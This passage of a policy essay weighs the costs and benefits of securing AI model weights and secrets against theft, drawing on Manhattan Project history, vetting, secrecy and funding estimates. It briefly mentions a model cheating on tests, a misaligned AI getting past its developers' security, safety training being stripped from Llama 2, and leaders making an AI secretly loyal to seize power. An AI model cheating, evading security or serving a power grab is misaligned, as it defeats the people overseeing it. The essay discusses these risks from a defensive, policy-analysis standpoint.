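Compartments can also keep a project's own staff from noticing a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled an example from the Manhattan Project. Staff at the Oak Ridge uranium enrichment plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they were safe because they would never have that much in one place. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, which was how they were handling it. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, noticed the problem. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, then insisted that the staff at Oak Ridge be told enough to work safely.

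An AI project could make a similar mistake. A researcher who wants to know why a model cheats on tests may need to see its training data, how the company rewarded it, and records of what it did. If each is in a different compartment, the researcher needs three approvals and may not know what to ask for.

It is unclear how much tighter security slows safety research at today's companies. The Free Press Journal reports that Rosen, the former National Security Council official, says isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow AI model development. These restrictions would presumably slow safety researchers too, since they use many of the same systems.

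Compartments may also leave fewer people able to object. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its researchers raised, KTVU reported. If only a handful of employees had known how the model behaved, perhaps nobody would have spoken up. In a classified project, an employee who took a concern outside the project could also go to prison.

The remedy at Oak Ridge was to let people with relevant knowledge see information across compartments. An AI company could give a small safety team the same access, along with a protected way to report problems to a regulator. Each person with this access is another possible spy, but an evaluator who can read everything doesn't need to be able to copy the weights.

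### The expulsion of Qian Xuesen

Vetting can drive away people a project needs. Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question its missile engineers. But in June 1950 the army withdrew his security clearance because of alleged communist links.

Qian then prepared to travel to China. Officials stopped him and seized his papers, which turned out to contain nothing classified. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years, hoping his knowledge would become outdated, and let him leave in 1955 in exchange for captured American airmen.

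Day's *A dragon in winter* says the government never proved that Qian was a communist or a spy, and describes how a bureaucratic effort to keep him in the country escalated into deportation. According to Macmillan's *Qian Xuesen*, a 1999 congressional report still called him a spy, though his supporters said the report lacked evidence. At least one official accusation could not have been true. A 1998 intelligence briefing said that Qian had worked on the Titan missile, but Aftergood's *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* (2008) points out that the first contract to develop it dates from October 1955, after Qian had left.

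Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. In 1966 one of its missiles carried an atomic bomb to a target in the Xinjiang desert. Dan Kimball, a former US navy secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to the Los Angeles Times' *One year ago* (2010).

UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024) reports that two American authors claimed soon after the test that China would not otherwise have had nuclear weapons and missiles until the late 1970s. That would mean the United States had saved China about a decade. This is probably an exaggeration, because China also received Soviet help in the 1950s and Qian might have moved back anyway. But he was evidently still useful after five years away from secret work. Although some of his facts were out of date, he could train engineers and organise a rocket programme, and spies find such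 skills hard to steal.

An impartial observer would mind a similar loss in AI only if the researchers left a careful project for a less careful one.

### Whom to vet

AI companies could lose many people this way. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a study cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. China is the main alternative employer and recruits actively.

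In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using them. Any foreign safety researchers at the company therefore couldn't study two of its most powerful models until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

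Some American senators want stricter rules for the Energy Department's national laboratories. In a letter reported by The Washington Times (2026), they argued that vetting cannot reliably identify Chinese citizens with ties to the Communist Party, and that China's government can force even those without such ties to hand over what they learn. The second point is a real problem, since an honest employee may have relatives in China whom officials can threaten. But excluding people by nationality misses other spies. Ted Hall and David Greenglass, who both spied on the Manhattan Project while working for it, were born in New York.

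Even a fairly accurate check rejects many honest people when spies are rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 Manhattan Project employees are known to have spied for the Soviet Union. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its check flags 80% of spies and 2% of honest people. It will catch one or two spies and wrongly flag about 40 honest employees. If the company applies the same check only to the 50 people who can copy the weights, it will wrongly flag about one.

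Just Security recommends this kind of graduated vetting. Most employees would get only basic checks, people who use unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest scrutiny. American export law would still complicate safety work. Companies might have to keep Chinese citizens away from tests that try to draw weapons-related information out of a model, because the law could restrict who may see the answers.

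Formal security clearances are also slow to obtain. Most American experts on AI security work outside the government, and existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Governments could reduce this problem by clearing some outside experts in advance.

### What General Groves hid from Congress

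Secrecy can also protect leaders from oversight. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes three aims of security in the Manhattan Project. It largely achieved two of them, which were to keep out enemy spies and to keep most of the project's own scientists, Congress and the public from understanding what was going on. It failed at the other, which was to keep out spies from allies such as the Soviet Union.

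General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, feared that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off funding, or investigate its leaders after the war. He later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. The effort to hide the project from politicians may therefore have made it easier for spies to steal its secrets. Other factors also helped the spies, including a feud between the two agencies responsible for catching them.

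Wellerstein warns that controls on information tend to last, whether or not they stop a technology from spreading. American law still treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, more than 80 years after the first test. During the early Cold War, secrecy may have helped the United States build a huge thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying how catastrophic a war would be. If the same happened with AI, governments might rely on dangerous systems before anyone outside a small group had asked whether they were safe.

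Some decisions about AI are already moving out of public view. A 2026 US executive order provided for the government to see certain new models before anyone else, with a classified threshold to determine which ones. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this as part of a shift in which national security officials, rather than open politics, decide who may use advanced AI.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, proposes more of it for high-risk AI models. Governments would classify these models and the methods used to build them, and require clearances for staff. Intermediate-risk models would be subject to requirements for both openness about safety and protection of secrets, and low-risk models would be left alone. This would spare most developers, but the models that most need outside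 scrutiny would be the most secret. The plan would be safer if classification expired unless somebody renewed it, and if independent inspectors and legislators had full access.

### One project instead of several

A government might go further and merge its country's leading AI companies, partly to protect them better. In an online essay, Davidson and Hadshar examine whether a single Western project to build AGI would be a good idea. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could draw on the best government security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it were big enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several separate companies.

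Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Merging the companies would reduce this to 10%, provided that thieves tried no harder. If the merged project attracted more determined attacks that raised its chance of theft to 40%, the merger would barely reduce the risk. Alternatively, the government could help each company cut its chance to 2%, which would also reduce the combined chance to about 10%, without a merger.

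Davidson and Hadshar think the main drawback of tighter security is concentrated power. With no domestic competitors, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Leaders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them and use it to seize control of the country, perhaps permanently.

A merger would also reduce racing between Western companies, which is a substantial benefit, but China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the merged project's results. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would be harmful overall, though they are very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so someone who thinks it is much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

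Checks and balances could make a single project safer, but once its leaders had a decisive advantage, they could ignore those checks more easily than they could abolish a competing company. Setting common security standards for several companies seems a better first step than merging them, because a government can still merge them later but would find it hard to split up a project that is already powerful.

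### Six weeks

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next major model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve both security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from teams that train and run models, so the company wasn't taking people away from safety research to guard the weights. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

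Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a careful company is three months ahead, a six-week delay halves its lead. In the race model, that does as much harm as a theft that halves the lead, unless the company uses the time to make its AI safer.

If the aim is only to preserve the lead, a delay for security is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of theft × months of lead that a theft would cost > months of delay

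Six weeks is about 1.4 months. In the earlier example of a model that doubles the pace of research, a theft by a rival with as many chips cost the company nine months of its lead. Security would have to make such a theft about 15 percentage points less likely to repay the delay. A rival with few chips gained only about one month, so on this measure, even perfect security would not repay six weeks. (Better security may protect several later models too, which spreads the cost. But if the new restrictions also slow research by 5%, the company loses another two and a half weeks every year.)

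Delay can also affect total risk in several ways. The next table uses invented figures for a careful project and a less careful rival, and leaves out the benefit of preventing theft.

| Situation | Chance careful project / rival succeeds first | Risk if careful project / rival does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60% / 40% | 10% / 20% | 14% |
| Careful project delays, only for security | 50% / 50% | 10% / 20% | 15% |
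| Careful project delays and improves its alignment | 50% / 50% | 8% / 20% | 14% |
| Both delay and improve their alignment | 60% / 40% | 8% / 18% | 12% |

Delay is clearly good only in the last row, where it slows the whole frontier and both projects use the time well. One company's delay may not slow the frontier much. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He thought this had real commercial consequences for Anthropic, and the delay didn't prevent ChatGPT from setting off a race.

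A delay has more effect if rivals copy it or depend on the company's models. Followers who rely heavily on distillation, for instance, have to wait for a better model to distil. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top", because good practices attract employees, and competitors then adopt those practices. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators after Anthropic had done so fits this account. But a company gives up much less by admitting a few evaluators than by delaying for six weeks.

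Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. A careful company that falls behind may therefore lose influence over its rivals but also put less pressure on them to hurry. The loss of influence probably matters more when the rivals are reckless, and the reduced pressure matters more when they are nearly as careful.

### Which protections are worth their cost?

The protections that do most to stop weights from leaking are often not the ones that hide most from the public.

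| Measure | Protection for weights | Cost to openness about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting how much data can leave a data centre | High, except for very popular services | Almost none |
| Requiring several people to approve any transfer of weights | High against a lone insider | Almost none |
| Letting outsiders study a model only on the company's computers | High if copying is hard | Small, and much less than excluding them |
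| Strictly vetting the few people who can copy weights | Moderate | Small |
| Excluding all foreign employees | Moderate, but misses domestic spies | Large if it removes safety researchers |
| Classifying all test results and incidents | Low | Very large |
| Forbidding staff to take safety concerns to a regulator | Almost none | Very large |

A law can require both strong security and openness. Anthropic has proposed rules that would make developers secure their weights, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would also protect whistleblowers and penalise false statements.

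In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American government AI safety institutes share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents with their foreign counterparts by default, and withhold model weights, algorithmic secrets and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Detailed methods for testing models for dangerous abilities are harder to classify. Other institutes need them to check a company's claims, but a thief could use them to get dangerous help from a stolen model. An institute could publish the test results and give the full instructions only to evaluators it trusts.

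## Is this the best use of an extra person or dollar?

Preventing AI theft is probably a very good use of an experienced security engineer's time, but the case is weaker for money and for people who would have to retrain. Companies and governments will do much of the work anyway, so outsiders can contribute most by developing protections that no company would pay for alone. Even these protections reduce existential risk only if theft does more harm than the racing and secrecy that come with preventing it.

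### How security became a recommended career

People who work on existential risk began recommending security careers in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs). They worried that a malicious or careless group might steal powerful AI and be the first to deploy it. They also thought theft could make AI races less stable and lead to hasty deployment. In a footnote, they added that a project with a comfortable lead would probably spend more on safety checks if it was confident that nobody would steal its technology in the meantime.

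Zabel and Muehlhauser also had trouble hiring. Their employer, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018. Good candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere, often in more prestigious jobs. The pair guessed that organisations reducing catastrophic risks could use 3 to 15 such people at the time, and that demand would probably pass 25 within ten years and might pass 75.

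Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that even the safest routes to artificial general intelligence would need an extraordinary security effort, because states would target the developers. One commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, replied that stopping a state probably requires another state's help.

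The career adviser 80,000 Hours followed in 2023 with *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, is more selective and recommends the work mainly to people who already have security experience, because they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. The first round of the *Navigators Incubator* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) will pay people for up to two years to plan ambitious projects in AI security.

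This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people advised one another. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish for feedback on their post, Ladish and Heim thanked Muehlhauser for feedback on theirs, and 80,000 Hours thanked Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security at Coefficient Giving.

### What would happen anyway

AI companies have grown their security teams quickly without much outside help. In 2022, Anthropic's security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double. Governments also want to protect their countries' technology, as the American accusations against Chinese companies show.

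Far fewer people work on preventing theft in order to reduce existential risk. Chaver estimates in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that about 120 people, equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time workers, have made significant progress on a group of related problems, including theft, tampering, misuse and verification. Only 30 to 40 of them work on securing weights and algorithms, for example by developing SL5 (protection against top states) or rules for AI companies. That is equivalent to about 15 full-time workers if they spend as much of their time on it as the others do. Chaver calls the investigation shallow, and the count must leave out most of the companies' own security staff, since Anthropic alone employs more than it includes.

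The small number of people working to prevent theft from AI projects is not enough to make it a priority. A small field is often a good place to work because the most useful tasks haven't been done yet, but AI safety has many small fields. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2025) suggests that no significant project is working on most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better.

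### Where companies stop short

A company will pay for protection only up to the amount it expects to save. Suppose a theft would cost a company $5 billion, and a $200 million programme would cut the chance of one by two percentage points. The programme would save the company $100 million on average, so the company would not buy it. But $200 million might be a low price if we also count the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

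Companies also have little reason to pay for research that their rivals can use. If a new way of isolating a data centre costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of five companies, together they would gain $50 million by sharing the cost. But each could use the results without paying, so each would prefer the others to pay. The problem is especially severe for research on SL5, because it may take years and the first companies to apply it would be slowed down relative to their competitors. RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security could require investments well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

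Security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for model weights, according to Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This may be partly because companies that hire their rivals' researchers gain from leaks as well as lose from them, so they may not want leaks to become rarer across the industry.

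### An explicit estimate

Consider a programme that employs 20 specialists for five years, or 100 person-years of work. At $500,000 a year each, including their equipment, it would cost $50 million. It would more than double the roughly 15 full-time workers who now work on theft because of existential risk. Its effect can be written as

risk removed = share that would not have happened anyway × (cut in the chance of theft × (risk per theft − added racing) − lost scrutiny)

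The table gives invented values for a programme that aims to stop state espionage. The last column shows how much each value would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the benefit to disappear.

| Input | Value | Benefit disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | Only 0% |
| Cut in the chance of a major theft | 2 percentage points | 0.3 points |
| Existential risk that such a theft adds | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
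| Risk from extra racing if theft went from certain to impossible | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Risk from lost scrutiny | 0.004 points | 0.024 points |

The risk per theft combines the 1.5 points from the earlier illustration of conflicting race models with 0.3 points for the danger that the stolen system spreads further. The estimate is then

50% × (2% × (1.8 − 0.6) − 0.004) = 0.010 percentage points

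or one part in 10,000, for $50 million.

The share of the work that would have happened anyway changes the size of this result but not its sign. If companies would have done 90% of the work themselves, the programme would remove 0.002 points instead of 0.010. The formula assumes that the companies' work would have caused the same extra racing and secrecy.

Changing any of the other four inputs can make the programme harmful. The risk per theft is the most worrying, because it differs between models. If a smaller lead doesn't make projects less careful, theft adds only 0.3 points, and the programme raises risk by 0.005 points. But someone who rejects the race models on this point should probably also doubt that a bigger prize would make projects more reckless. If neither effect exists, the programme lowers risk by 0.001 points, a tenth of the original estimate.

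Ineffective security can also do harm, because the added secrecy reduces outside scrutiny of a company without stopping many thieves. A programme that made theft only 0.2 points less likely but hid just as much from outsiders would raise risk slightly. One that made theft ten points less likely would reduce risk by 0.058 points, nearly six times the original estimate.

There is almost no direct evidence about how many thefts 100 person-years of work would prevent. The two-point cut in the chance of theft might represent a one-in-ten chance of research that makes theft 20 percentage points less likely. The cut also has to apply to every leading project, because if several companies have similar models, protecting one may send the thief to another. This is a reason to work on designs and standards that all of them can use.

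### Criminals first, or states?

Hendrycks would prioritize the lower security levels. He considers protection against superpowers daunting and arguably much less important than stopping terrorists, criminals and insiders, which SL3 or SL4 would mostly achieve. Terrorist groups can't be reliably deterred, unlike great powers, which can deter each other. He also expects that securing AI projects against superpowers would make American companies much less competitive.

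Other safety researchers want SL5 in place before AI makes AI research about ten times faster, since a thief with enough chips would get the same speedup. Some would accept an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail over two years. The researchers also worry that spies could secretly use the model on the company's own computers to develop weapons, without removing the weights.

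We can repeat the estimate for a programme against criminals and insiders who would publish the weights. Suppose the same 100 person-years would make publication four percentage points less likely, because these attackers are easier to stop, but only 20% of that reduction is additional, because companies already want this protection. Suppose also that the programme does not increase racing and that lost scrutiny subtracts 0.001 points from the benefit. The harm from each theft comes from the earlier comparison of a state that might leak a stolen model with a thief who publishes it at once.

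| Programme | Risk removed if an equal open model appears after four months | Risk removed if none appears for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping states | 0.008 points | 0.012 points |
| Stopping publication by criminals and insiders | 0.003 points | 0.039 points |

On these figures, an outsider does more good by working to stop espionage by states, as long as open models are only months behind. If governments stop developers from publishing dangerous models, Hendrycks's order becomes much better. His order is also safer for someone who distrusts the race models, because the second row doesn't use them.

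The two sides disagree more about what matters most than about what to do now. Every company should reach SL3 soon, and most of the measures this requires also help against states. But work on SL5 needs to start early, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers can take years to arrange. A company that waits until its models start to automate research may finish too late. Outsiders could therefore pay for SL5 research now and leave companies to pay for most of the work on lower levels themselves.

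### Weights or secrets?

In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Sella Nevo of RAND said his team started with weights because they combine everything that goes into a model. Training GPT-4 cost $78 million by one estimate, but someone with the weights of a similar model could produce about 750 words for less than half a cent.

Protecting secrets deserves more attention than it gets, but it is neglected partly because it is so hard. The highest level of security that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe might require some researchers to live on site, and would prevent anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This could slow AI researchers down a lot, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas. Experts consulted for the study mostly agreed that strong protection was expensive and that some purposes required it, but they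 did not generally agree that it was worthwhile. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the study is a poor guide to how much research a company would lose.

Model weights are the better place to start, because they can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Protecting a secret therefore also requires protecting the weights of the models that use it. An outsider interested in secrets might first study which few are worth strict protection and what each measure would cost, questions that Barnett and Scher also raise. If there turned out to be no affordable way to protect them, the research would at least spare companies the effort.

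### Research, standards or a job inside a company

Chaver describes three stages in getting a new protection into use. A research group defines the problem, engineers build and test a solution, and companies adopt it through sales, shared standards or law. The first stage can have a lot of influence for little money. For example, RAND's security levels now appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy promoted a way to check where AI chips are. The idea later appeared in the US government's AI plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

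The second stage has the biggest gap, since few organisations outside the AI companies turn such proposals into working systems. Such a project could test an SL5 computing cluster against skilled attackers. But it needs people who know how AI companies work, or it may produce something no company can use. Lawmakers can't easily skip this stage, because few technical standards are ready for them to adopt, according to Chaver.

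A job on a frontier company's security team is the most direct option, but if one applicant turns it down, the company will usually hire someone else. An applicant who would do the work 10% better than that replacement adds about a tenth of the job's value by taking it. Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore limited their case to people who would do the job better than their replacement or understand the risks better. They hoped such people would improve a company's approach to accidents as well as theft.

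In *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, a careers mentor describes meeting many people who want to retrain as security specialists and warns against an oversupply. People who build or run computer systems may do more by staying in those jobs, where they can make the systems secure from the start.

### Compared with alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose that misaligned AI accounts for ten percentage points of existential risk, that 1,000 people work on the problem, and that doubling their number for five years would remove one of those points. Adding 20 people would remove about 0.02 points, twice as much as the security programme against states. That programme would reduce risk more only if doubling the number of alignment researchers would remove less than half a point.

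Nobody knows whether an extra person or dollar would do more good in security than in alignment research. Chaver points out that security problems are better defined than alignment problems and that engineers already have many techniques for solving them. But a misaligned AI much more capable than its developers might get past any security they designed, while good alignment research would address its goals directly.

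But the 20 people in the calculation aren't interchangeable. If experienced security engineers would be a third as productive as trained alignment researchers, moving them to alignment would remove about 0.007 points instead of 0.010. Retraining alignment researchers as security engineers would probably be a mistake for the same reason.

Security and alignment work also make each other more valuable. Ladish points out that many alignment plans depend on developers being careful, for instance when they use AI systems to help with safety research. Somebody who stole those systems might ignore the plan. Safety training can't prevent this, since Ladish's research group removed it from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Security is less useful if nobody knows how to align the models it protects, though it may give researchers more time to find out.

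Money is currently less scarce than people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up these fields in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). One alignment organisation received $160 million, over three times the cost of the imagined security programme. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

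*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Very few people can find and check projects for them. An ordinary donor who gives to a security group may therefore only save a large funder money. A security expert could achieve more by helping a funder choose between proposals than by working on one of them. Donors can still help where large funders are slow, or where a research group needs money that doesn't come from an AI company.

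### Compared with verifiable agreements

Work on agreements to slow AI development is a closer competitor, because it needs many of the same skills. An agreement is much easier to reach if each side can check what the other's chips are doing. Engineers would have to build devices that report this accurately even when a government tries to tamper with them. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a list of problems that need more experts, suggests work on power sensors, taps on data-centre networks and mechanisms built into chips. It also includes a plan for bringing such devices up to SL5.

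In the earlier example, total risk fell by two percentage points when both projects delayed and used the time well. If an agreement would achieve the same, a verification programme would reduce risk as much as the security programme by making that agreement half a percentage point more likely. That seems easy to achieve with 100 person-years of work, though politics may block an agreement however good the technology is.

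Security could also help an agreement last. If two countries slow down but a third steals their best model and keeps developing it, both may decide to race again. If any major theft would end the agreement and its benefits, a security programme that made theft two points less likely would protect 2% of the agreement's two points of benefit, or 0.04 points, and half of that would be additional. This adds 0.002 points to the programme's value if the chance of an agreement is 10%, and 0.010 points, doubling the programme's value, if the chance is 50%.

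Barnett and Scher favour an international halt and think that theft of weights would complicate coordination. But they ask whether some security would be bad because it prevents countries from seeing each other's projects. Making an agreement half a percentage point less likely would cancel the security programme's whole benefit. Hiding research plans and the scale of training is more likely to hinder an agreement than protecting weights is.

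Barnett and Scher also doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be stable, since it needs security that keeps out terrorists but not rival states. A verified agreement avoids this problem, because inspectors can check a protected project with its owner's permission.

Chaver counts only 20 to 30 people working on ways to verify what data centres are doing, slightly fewer than work on preventing theft. A hardware security engineer could work on either problem, and a device that resists tampering by a state may help with both. Verification is probably at least as good a choice for such an engineer as preventing theft, unless they think an agreement is very unlikely.
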